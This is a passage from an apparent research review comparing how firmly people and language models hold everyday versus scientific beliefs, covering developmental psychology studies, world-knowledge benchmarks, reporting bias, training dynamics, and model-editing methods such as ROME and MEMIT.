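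Knowing the science for longer does not seem to reduce the delay. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same task to 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The delay was 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 seconds for the older adults. Older people generally respond more slowly, but the delay was also a larger share of their response time, at about 15% against 10%. The effect of intuition was large (a partial eta squared of 0.58, where 0.14 conventionally counts as large).

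The older group included science professors, whose average delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for people outside universities. Shtulman and Harrington treat the three delays as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant. But ten science professors are too few to rule out a real reduction. The questions also covered ten sciences, most of which the science professors did not work in.

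In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (2024), Shtulman and Young tried to remove the conflict by teaching. They gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter, which stated the scientific principles and corrected common mistakes. The lesson on matter, for example, explained that vapours are material despite being invisible, and that lightning is visible but not material. In the subject students had studied, accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap between these and the intuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay shrank a little over the session, but by no more in the subject they had studied than in the other. The lesson seems to have helped students choose the right answer without stopping the wrong one from occurring to them.

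People also explain each other's actions by their purpose, and young children extend this to nature, saying for example that it rains so that flowers can drink. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested whether scientists still do this. They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion", some with a time limit and some without. Under time pressure, the scientists accepted more of these explanations, though they still did well on control questions. They accepted fewer than undergraduates or other adults their age, but no fewer than humanities scholars. Long education therefore seems to weaken the habit, while training in physical science seems to have little further effect. However, a hurried reader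 might take "to stop soil erosion" to mean only that moss has this effect, which is true.

These experiments show that an old idea can compete with a new one, not that people still believe the old one. Someone who needs an extra half-second to agree that the earth orbits the sun does not secretly think otherwise. Shtulman (2026), in *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?*, suggests that people keep two representations of the sun, one from watching it cross the sky and one from school, and the one from school usually determines what they say.

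An earlier belief can return after brain damage. Shtulman and Harrington describe studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease, given as much time as they wanted, often judged that the sun and the wind are alive and that flowers are not, as young children do. They were also more likely than healthy people of their age to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals can drink. This resembles an edit wearing off after decades. The patients lost the taught belief first, although they had presumably held it since childhood.

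All of this evidence concerns intuitions that science contradicts. Nobody teaches students that dropped cups rise, so the experiments suggest only by analogy that students would still believe cups fall if they were taught otherwise.

### A God who listens to one prayer at a time

In religion, the abstract idea is a doctrine and the intuitive one is everyday psychology. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, first compared what students said about God with how they understood stories about him. Of the 18 students who completed both tasks, 94% agreed on a questionnaire that God knows everything and can do several mental tasks at once. The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy trapped in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere. Before long, God pushes a rock aside and frees him.

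The students then said whether particular information had been in the story. They were right 86% of the time about ordinary details, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. Other items gave God human limits, for example by stating that God had just finished answering the other prayer before helping the boy. None of these items had been in the stories, but 61% of the time the students said they had been.

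Barrett and Keil considered whether the students had got this idea from the stories themselves. In a second study, 81 students had the text in front of them and no time limit. Some read about God, some about Superman, and some about three invented beings, Mog, Beebo and Swek, who were described as having godlike powers. The scores below are accuracy on the items about human limits divided by accuracy on ordinary details, so a student who did equally well on both would score 1.

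| Main character | Score |
|---|---|
| Mog, Beebo and Swek | 0.93 |
| God, after students rated God's powers | 0.77 |
| God | 0.62 |
| God, with instructions to imagine something radically different from a human | 0.56 |
| Superman | 0.46 |

The high score for the invented beings shows that the wording did not force anyone to imagine human limits. However, these students could look back at a description of the characters' powers, which probably helped. Students who had just rated God's powers also scored higher than those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Telling students to think of God as radically unlike a human did not help at all.

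A third study avoided leading questions by asking 13 students to retell four stories in their own words. Half of the 52 retellings gave God human limits that were not in the original stories. In one story, for example, a jet landed near two singing birds, and a student wrote that the noise was so loud that God couldn't hear the birds.

The samples were small, and many of the students in the first study were atheists or agnostics answering about a God they did not believe in. The stories also required God to act at particular times and places, as a human-like character would. Still, the results fit *Attributes of God* (2016), which reports that people more readily give God a human psychology than a human body. People seem to rely on everyday psychology when they have to follow a story about God, but they keep the doctrine and return to it when asked about theology.

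### Flexible common sense and stubborn politics

Some everyday beliefs change. By about age eight, most children no longer think that the sun is alive. In Shtulman and Harrington's study, science professors were only 9 percentage points less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, compared with 20 points for people outside universities. Children also extend and correct their intuitive theories without a teacher. These findings are evidence against the firmness of intuitive theories but not of core knowledge, because none of these people gave up a belief as basic as the solidity of objects.

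Folk psychology also varies between cultures. In 1984, Joan Miller compared how people in Chicago and in Mysore, India, explained what someone they knew had done. American adults mentioned personality more often than Indian adults, who more often mentioned the situation. Young children in the two countries were much more alike, so people seem to learn this difference as they grow up. Both groups still assumed that people have reasons for what they do. Cultures may share only a small part of folk psychology and differ on much of the rest.

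People hold some political beliefs more firmly than others. The political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed their answers on policy questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, almost as if they were choosing at random. Their party loyalty was far more stable.

Education can harden political divisions. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people with different political outlooks disagreed more about the dangers of climate change when they knew more science and were better with numbers. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that stubborn intuitions may help explain why scientific knowledge so often fails to make people accept climate science. Group loyalty seems a better explanation here, since an intuition that everyone shares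 would not divide people along political lines.

A person might therefore change their mind about a plastics ban quickly but vote for the same party for fifty years. If supporting the ban became a sign of party loyalty, they might hold that view as stubbornly as they stick to their party. An experiment on contested opinions should distinguish those that signal group membership from those that do not, because a result for one kind may not hold for the other.

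### Why everyday beliefs resist change in people

If core knowledge is innate, we would expect people to hold it more firmly than anything they learn at school. A language model has no innate knowledge, since its weights start as random numbers.

People also form everyday beliefs first. By the time children hear about atoms, they have spent years handling solid objects, and they use what they know about those objects to make sense of the new idea. A language model's training has no comparable early stage, because developers usually mix documents such as nursery rhymes and physics papers together. The model may still learn common, simple patterns before rare, complicated ones, but it has finished learning both by the time anyone tries to edit it.

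Perception constantly confirms many everyday beliefs. A person who became convinced that dropped cups rise would learn otherwise the next time they dropped one. A model that reads only text never sees a cup fall, and if its weights are fixed, nothing it reads after an edit will permanently restore the old belief. Models that also train on images and video have some visual evidence, but they too stop learning from it when training ends.

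Shtulman and Harrington point out that ordinary language has an effect similar to that of perception. People talk about sunrise as though the sun moved, and about warm coats as though coats produced heat. This influence applies fully to a model, because such phrases are common in its training text, and they could reinforce mistaken intuitions as well as true ones. A model might therefore answer that the earth moves around the sun even though it has also learned many sentences that describe the sun as moving.

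People also rely on everyday beliefs whenever they act. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys they were too young to grasp. After a few minutes, the babies responded to another person's reaching much as older infants do. Later mitten studies have had mixed results. If acting does help people to understand agents, a text-trained model lacks that help, but it does use everyday beliefs to predict words. Continuing a story about a dropped glass depends on a roughly correct belief about what happens to dropped glasses, and the model uses such beliefs much more often than the inverse-square law. Editing the everyday belief would then disturb more of its predictions, which is close to Quine's reason for expecting a belief to be secure.

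Political loyalty has a different source, since people who abandon their party's position may lose friends or standing. A model has neither to lose, so if its political position is hard to change, the cause is more likely the text it learned from or how its developers trained it to discuss politics.

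## How well language models know everyday physics and psychology

If a model expects a dropped cup to fall in one story and to float in the next, it barely holds the belief that dropped cups fall. An experimenter who got it to answer that cups rise would have overcome little resistance. It would also be hard to tell whether the edit or the wording of the question had changed the answer.

There is some direct evidence that unstable knowledge is easier to change. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained only on Wikipedia and compares copies saved at different points in training. Some of the model's answers switched between right and wrong from one copy to the next. The more often an answer had switched, the more readily the finished model gave a false answer when the prompt asserted it.

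### Tests of basic knowledge

The Elements of World Knowledge test, or EWoK, covers 11 areas, including how objects interact, where things are in relation to each other and how people treat each other. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built each item from two contexts and two sentences that could follow them. In one item, somebody either drops or lifts an object, which then moves either toward the ground or away from it. A model gets half a point for each of these that holds:

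*p*(toward the ground | dropped) > *p*(toward the ground | lifted)

*p*(away from the ground | lifted) > *p*(away from the ground | dropped)

Each line compares the same sentence in two contexts, so a model can't score higher just because "toward the ground" is a more common phrase. Guessing scores 50%. The best of the 20 open models tested scored 80%, and people scored 95%. On average, the models scored highest on social interactions (86%) and lowest on spatial relations (62%), where people scored 96%.

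Ivanova and colleagues also made five versions of the test with different names, objects and places. These changes should make no difference, but the scores of two models varied by 7 percentage points between versions, compared with 2 for people. If a model's answer about a dropped object depends on which object it is or who dropped it, its belief about dropping is at best inconsistent.

Those models are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still cites the 2024 finding, rather than a newer one, that models did worse than people on EWoK.

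In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested models that accept images and video as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, from knowing that hidden objects still exist to using tools, and gave them to 230 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and two OpenAI models.

| Ability | People | o1 | GPT-4o |
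|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88 | 57 | 53 |
| Taking another person's viewpoint | 92 | 55 | 43 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 75 | 59 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Understanding intentions | 82 | 88 | 85 |
| Using tools | 92 | 98 | 97 |
| Average of all 12 | 87 | 75 | 69 |

Both models beat people at understanding intentions but did badly on hidden objects, which even babies seem to understand. However, some of the hidden-object questions used videos of a ball under shuffled cups. A model that loses track of the cups will fail these questions even if it treats the ball as still existing.

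A follow-up experiment paired 45 of the questions with altered pictures that reversed the right answer. One original question shows a bridge that seems to narrow with distance. A model that always answers that bridges keep their width would get this question right but fail on a picture of a bridge that actually narrows. Almost no model did equally well on both sets. GPT-4o was among the models that did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered pictures, so it probably relied on what such pictures usually show.

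Newer models are much better at working out what other people believe. One experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models where a person would look for an object that was no longer where they had left it. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the place where the person would expect to find it, while GPT-4o gave that place between 43% and about 77%, depending on the version of the story.

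Acting on such knowledge seems harder. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. On the tasks with false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34%. Physical scenes also remain difficult. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that 13 models did much worse on written descriptions of active scenes than on those of static scenes.

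Researchers need access to a model's weights to edit them, so they often work with small open models, which tend to know less. On one measure for false-belief stories in *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 89, but the open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 55. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that OLMo 2, another open model, has partly learned stock responses to words about mental states, and these responses can outweigh what happens in the story. An experimenter who tried to edit folk psychology in such a model might change only its response to the word "thinks".

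### Reporting bias

People seldom write down what everyone knows, a tendency that Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called reporting bias in a 2013 paper. For example, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) recounts that the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe". A program that judged how often things happen by counting phrases would rank murder as more common than breathing. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle of conversation that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody needs to hear that a banana is yellow, so writers have more reason to mention its colour when it is brown.

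In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias, even though the models learn only from text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias still makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because unlikely events are newsworthy.

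But a vast amount of text relies on everyday knowledge without stating it. Training on "She dropped the glass and went to find a broom" rewards a model for inferring that the glass fell and broke, even though the sentence mentions neither.

According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), a model becomes slightly more likely to state a fact each time the fact appears in its training data, then loses some of that gain before the next appearance. A model would therefore have little time to forget a regularity that appears in some form in almost every batch of text.

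It is less clear how much a model learns from facts that a text implies but doesn't state. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes evidence that reading "a robin is a bird" during pretraining does not make a model more likely to predict "robins can fly". Trained models can make this kind of inference when the first fact is in the prompt. *LMEnt* also found that, among facts that came up more than a thousand times, the ones its model got right more often appeared with both names in full instead of as "he" or "the city".

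Reporting bias therefore suggests that training text gives a model little support for the sentence "unsupported things fall", but the many stories about dropped glasses probably give it strong support for expecting things to fall. An edit might easily change its answer to "Do unsupported cups fall?" while dropped cups still fell in the stories it wrote. This gap between answers and expectations should be smaller for the inverse-square law, because textbooks both state the law and use it to solve problems. An experimenter who only asked direct questions could then conclude that everyday beliefs are easier to edit than theoretical ones, even though the edit had barely changed the expectations that matter most.

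### What models learn first

If everyday knowledge came first in training, later knowledge might depend on it, as it seems to in children. To find out what comes first, researchers test copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way on 91 small tasks. The models first learned to copy text, then to manipulate words and find facts in a passage, then to do simple logic and recall world knowledge, and finally to do multi-step arithmetic. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. But the world knowledge tasks covered facts people learn at school, such as capitals and currencies, and did not test whether models know that dropped things fall.

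*Probing Across Time* (2021) tested the model RoBERTa throughout its training and found that it learned grammar quickly but facts and common sense slowly. On most tests of facts and common sense, RoBERTa needed more than half of its training to come within 3% of its best score. The results give no evidence that it learned common sense before facts.

The order in which a model learns also depends on its training data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found in controlled experiments that changing the mix of training data changed which phases models went through as they learned to compare two things, and when those phases occurred. Liu, Sun and colleagues may have found similar learning orders partly because most large collections of text resemble each other. No study seems to have tested directly whether models learn everyday regularities before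 specialised facts.

### Whether early or frequent learning makes a belief resist change

Models tend to retain what they learn early. When they lose an ability through further training, the examples they learned first are typically the last they forget, but *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) describes the correlation as modest. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.995 between how quickly networks learned to classify an example and how often they remembered it after learning a second task. That figure comes from averages over groups of examples, which hide most of the variation between individual ones. An example's easiness may also explain both why it is learned quickly and why it is remembered. Both papers measure forgetting, whereas editing a belief requires the model to accept a different answer.

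How often an answer appears with a subject in training is more directly related to resistance to editing. *LMEnt* describes a test with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", where the edit counted as a success if the model continued with "Rome". Early in training, this worked 58 to 78% of the time. After about one full pass through Wikipedia, the model was much less likely to change a correct answer that had often appeared with the subject. Edits also succeeded less often when the false answer had often appeared with the subject, which is odd if familiarity makes a claim easier to accept.

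Models may also treat facts that change differently from facts that never do. *MuLan* (2024) reports that changeable facts are easier to update, even among equally frequent ones. If so, a model would give up its belief about who leads a country more readily than its belief about where the country is. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) instead reports that text in the prompt easily overrides facts that never change and has less effect on facts that change often. Both papers studied encyclopedic facts. Everyday regularities never change, so they would be expected to resist a prompt if *MuLan*'s result extends to them, and to give way if *DYNAMICQA*'s does. *DYNAMICQA*'s result is weak evidence for any particular belief, because all the factors in its analysis together explained only about 14% of the variation.

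These studies could not control what the models had read. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, did so by training small models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest. The key fails by bad luck one time in five, but in some games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. If the lock changes in a share *v* of games, the probability that it has changed after *k* failures of the key is

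*v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*) × 0.2ᵏ)

For a lock that changes in 5% of games, this gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The models learned this almost exactly, giving the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%. When the lock changed in 30% of games, they gave the hammer a probability of 67% after one failure.

Each failure had less effect on rules that had appeared in only 900 games than on rules the models had seen more often, so exposure alone did not entrench a rule. Perhaps the models had not seen the rarer rules often enough to learn how reliable they were. Familiar rules were firmer the less often they had failed. By that standard, the belief that cups fall should be very firm, because dropped cups almost always fall. But the games also showed the models exactly when to give up on a rule, and ordinary text does this much more for scientific theories than for the belief that cups fall.

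Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. The models learned to switch tools at the right time only if they already did so often enough for the training to reward it. None of 90 training runs taught them to switch after two failures when such switches made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions in the original games. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level succeeded. This fits the hypothesis that difficulty depends on how improbable the new behaviour is at the start, not on what kind of belief it contradicts.

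Expectations about everyday physics can also interfere with a model's ability to follow explicit instructions. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which players can change the rules so that, for example, lava becomes safe. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the move that fits the new rule minus the probability it gave to the move that fits ordinary expectations. Llama 3 70B scored −0.18 when the rules were in English, worse than the much smaller 8B version, and +0.29 when they were in computer code. If the model's belief about lava were deeply held, the format of the rule should not matter so much. The study also did not test a theoretical belief, for example with a game that has a different law of gravity.

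Some resistance to editing is unrelated to the content of the belief. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that models become worse at learning new facts late in pretraining. This would make every belief in a finished model harder to replace, whether everyday or theoretical.

### Damaging a few weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for the weights that matter most to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In one of their stories, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A model should complete a sentence about what is in the bag with "popcorn" and a sentence about what Sam believes is in it with "chocolate".

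They first estimated how sensitive the model's error on such stories was to each weight. In a trained model, changing one weight by a small amount *δ* increases the error by roughly

½ *F δ*²

where *F* is the average, over many stories, of the squared slope of the error with respect to that weight. They selected the weights with the highest *F* and left out any that were also important for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the selected weights with the average of the others in the same matrix. This changed at most 0.005% of the weights in a matrix.

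This small change lowered Llama 3 8B's average score on the stories from 62% to 49%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 67% to 43%. Changing random weights had no such effect. However, Wu and colleagues tried a range of sizes for the change and reported the most damaging one for each model, which probably exaggerates the effect. The version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions did worse overall but improved from 88% to 96% on false beliefs about what a container holds.

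The selected weights do not seem to be specific to theory of mind. Altering them also made most models worse at repeating a passage and at MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how these models track word order. Jamba, a model that handles word order differently, scored slightly higher after the change. The damaged models may have had trouble following the story, regardless of what they had learned about people.

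Li, Gao and colleagues suspect that core knowledge is spread widely across a model's weights because it comes up in many contexts. They suggest this is why describing the relevant concept in the prompt improved accuracy by more than 6%, but they did not test the idea by altering weights. If they are right, a small, local edit would be a poor way to change core knowledge.

Even if the weights had been specific to theory of mind, the damage would not show that a model can be given a new belief about people. Giving a model a new belief is harder than damaging it, because the change has to make one particular wrong answer more likely across many different questions, not just make the right answer less likely. Wu and colleagues' models became worse at keeping track of Sam's mistake, but nothing suggests that they came to believe that people can see through closed bags.

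A belief could also survive damage to a model's weights and still be easy to change. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that removing parts of a model's weights left common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, relatively unaffected. The same model's belief about the largest city might still change when it is given a new census.

### Observation and intervention

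Testing an unaltered model can show that it holds an everyday belief too unreliably for the belief to be entrenched, but a high score is not enough to show entrenchment. A model could answer every question about dropped cups correctly, and its beliefs about them could still change after training on a few hundred false documents.

Knowing how often a belief appears in text does not show why it resists change either. Writers constantly assume that cups fall, they rarely contradict it, and its denial is very implausible. If a model's belief that cups fall resisted change, any of these could explain why. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the others fixed, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did when they set how often each rule appeared and how often it failed.

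Once a model has finished training, the remaining option is to try to change the belief. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that research on editing had mostly concerned encyclopedic facts, and suggested using their paired sentences to study basic physical and social concepts. An experimenter could pick the items that a model gets right regardless of the names and objects in them, and compare them with scientific facts that it gets right just as reliably.

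## Experiments that edit a model's weights directly

Researchers developed the main weight-editing methods for facts about particular people and places, so the methods are poorly suited to everyday beliefs such as "unsupported things fall." Weight editing seems a natural way to compare how firmly a model holds different beliefs, because it targets a single claim, but if an edit to an everyday belief fails, the method may be the reason.

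### Causal tracing

ROME and MEMIT, the two methods behind most of these experiments, date from 2022 and came out of research into how models recall facts. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

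Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they recorded all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably get the answer wrong.
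3. In the restoration run, they added the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

If "Seattle" becomes much more probable in the third run, the restored state carries information that the model needs. The size of the increase is the state's indirect effect:

indirect effect = *p*(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − *p*(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

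Tracing shows where a model uses a piece of information, but that may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits can work well in many early layers, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stores the fact in that layer.

### How ROME inserts a fact

The memory that ROME edits is a single weight matrix, *W*, in a feed-forward network. The vector that enters the matrix is a key, which represents the subject. The vector that comes out is a value, which represents what the model knows about it. For each remembered pair,

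*Wk* ≈ *v*

ROME adds a new pair by finding a key and a value, then changing *W* so that the key produces the value. To find the key, it runs the subject's name through the model after various short random openings and averages the vectors that enter *W* at the last token of the name. To find the value, it searches for a vector that would make the model give the new answer if *W* produced it. The search also penalises changes to the model's prediction after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit moves it to Paris.

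The third step solves the least-squares problem for a new matrix, *W′*, that fits the new pair (*k*\*, *v*\*) exactly. The solution is

*W′* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the target value and the value the matrix currently gives. *C* measures how heavily existing keys use each direction, and the editor estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

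Suppose that keys have only two components, that *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that the new key *k*\* is (1, 1). Then *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (0.25, 1), and dividing by 1.25 gives (0.2, 0.8). The new key receives the whole change, because 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. An old key of (1, 0), which lies in the direction more common among old keys, receives only 20% of it, while an old key of (0, 1) receives 80%. ROME therefore makes most of its change in the direction where it will disturb fewer memories.

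To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96% of reworded prompts. The edits did little harm to facts about similar subjects. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not start describing the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

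### How MEMIT inserts thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its performance falls off after a few dozen edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to overcome this limit. It works out what the hidden state should be at the end of a range of layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of the model GPT-J, and spreads the necessary change across them. In each layer, it adds this to the weight matrix:

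Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of *R* are the intended changes to their values. *C*₀ is similar to *C*, but multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old memories. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the original in 99% of cases with MEMIT but only 50% with ROME.

As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT balances it against the old ones. The effect is easiest to see with one new fact and one layer. The share of the desired change that MEMIT then achieves is

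*q* / (1 + *q*), where *q* = *k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*

If *C*₀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, a new fact with the key (0, 1) gets 50% of the change it needs, while one with the key (1, 0) gets only 20%. So a subject whose key resembles those of many other subjects would be harder to edit, whichever claim about it is being changed. Later layers make up some of the shortfall, but an experimenter who did not know that the key matters might still mistake MEMIT's protection of old memories for a firmly held belief.

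### Why an everyday belief is a poor fit

Both methods need a subject, a relation and an object, and the subject is the hardest to supply for an everyday belief. The Space Needle has a distinctive name that the editor can use as a key, but "Unsupported things fall" has no such subject. An experimenter could edit "a dropped cup" so that the model continues with "rises", but ROME is supposed to leave similar subjects alone, so after a perfect edit the model would still continue "a dropped mug" with "falls". This precision is useful for moving a landmark to another city, but it leaves the model's general belief about gravity unchanged.

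The methods also store facts in only one direction, so an edit to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical beliefs with ROME, and they say MEMIT does not cover spatial, temporal or procedural knowledge, so their work leaves out much of everyday physics.

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, encountered the problem with subjects when they edited moral judgments in GPT-2 XL. One edit made the model associate cheating on an exam with creativity instead of dishonesty. ROME almost always produced the new judgment for the original wording. The new judgment appeared 79% of the time when they reworded the verb, for example by replacing "demonstrates" with "showcases", but only 27% of the time when they reworded the action. They had used the action as the subject, so rewording it changed the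 key that ROME's edit depends on. Low-rank adapters did much better, with 93% for reworded verbs and 86% for reworded actions. An edit about "letting go of a cup" could similarly fail to apply to "dropping a glass".

### Newer methods and what edits leave behind

Researchers have since replaced ROME and MEMIT with methods that do less damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that when either method makes one edit after another, the model loses other facts slowly at first and then breaks down. AlphaEdit (2025) takes MEMIT's update and removes the part that lies in the directions existing keys use most. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that this can weaken an edit whose key lies in those directions. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit protects old knowledge only approximately and, over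 long series of edits, often disturbs it more than MEMIT does.

BetaEdit tries to fix this. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes two other successors, EvoEdit and LOKI, which also aim to keep a model intact through a long series of edits. This differs from making a new belief deep, which AlphaEdit failed to do when Slocum and colleagues tested it.

Many tests overstate how well edits work. In one common procedure, the tester supplies the correct preceding words at each step of the answer, so the model only has to predict the next one. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, let models write their own answers instead and found that weight-editing methods performed poorly. *EtCon* (2025) similarly describes edited facts that are in the weights but do not consistently appear in what the model writes.

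The old fact can also survive the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a mask that switches off a small set of weights in a model edited with ROME or MEMIT. A single mask restored the original answer for more than 80% of the edits used to make it and 70% of other edits. The edits had apparently made the model attend too strongly to the edited subject, which kept it from giving the old answer. This resembles the finding that people's intuitions compete with the science they learn later. A successful edit is therefore not good evidence that the model has lost its old belief.

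### Repairing common sense

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, tested whether MEMIT is useful for more than encyclopedic facts. They asked GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL to judge whether short statements from two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q, were plausible. For example, "sunglasses block sun" is plausible and "tree kick ball" is not.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL judged whether commonsense statements were true or false with about 51% accuracy on PEP3k and 52% on 20Q, barely better than guessing, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning on examples, its accuracy rose to 77% and 74%, and causal tracing showed that early feed-forward layers were important. Gupta and colleagues took this as evidence that commonsense judgments depend on particular weights that an editing method can change. But the pattern appeared only after fine-tuning,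 so it may partly reflect where the model learned to sort statements into true and false.

They then adapted MEMIT, which originally makes its edit at the last token of the subject. Whether a tree can kick a ball depends as much on "kick" as on "tree", so they also tried editing at the verb and the object. They changed how they chose the layers too, and compared this version with fine-tuning the model on its mistakes. The table gives GPT-2 XL's F1 scores, which combine the share of right cases the model finds with the share of its finds that are right.

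| Method | PEP3k | 20Q |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 76.47 | 75.77 |
| Fine-tuning, stopped at its best score | 80.93 | 77.36 |
| Adapted MEMIT | 91.90 | 88.09 |

Adapted MEMIT beat fine-tuning by 10.97 points on PEP3k and 10.73 on 20Q. If anything, the comparison favored fine-tuning, because Gupta and colleagues used the test statements to decide when to stop training. With a fixed amount of training, fine-tuning corrected 99% of the mistakes on PEP3k but made 55% of the previously correct answers wrong. Adapted MEMIT corrected 88% of the mistakes and made 7% of the correct answers wrong.

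However, Gupta and colleagues only corrected mistakes. If the model rated it plausible that a tree could kick a ball, they edited it to rate this implausible. They never tried to turn a correct judgment into a wrong one, which a test of entrenchment would require. Correcting a mistake may be easier, because much of the model's training text about trees and kicking already supports the right answer. Fine-tuning did turn some correct answers into wrong ones, which is the closest the experiment came to overturning common sense. But this damage was accidental, and those judgments were probably not firmly entrenched, since the model was wrong about a quarter of the time.

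Gupta and colleagues wrote further statements to test how far each correction spread, and found that it spread little. The version of MEMIT that did best on PEP3k fixed 88% of the original mistakes in this test, but accuracy on paraphrases rose only from 34% to 37%. Accuracy stayed at 31% on statements that explained the answer, such as that trees have no legs. The edits also changed about 42% of the model's answers on related statements that they should have left alone.

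### Longer answers and unusual uses

The next benchmark replaced the true-or-false judgments with sentences. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) introduced CKEBench, which has 15,600 items from ATOMIC, a database of everyday knowledge. The items cover 23 relations, from what objects are for to how people react to one another. In one item, someone is about to get married and so wants to "live happily ever after".

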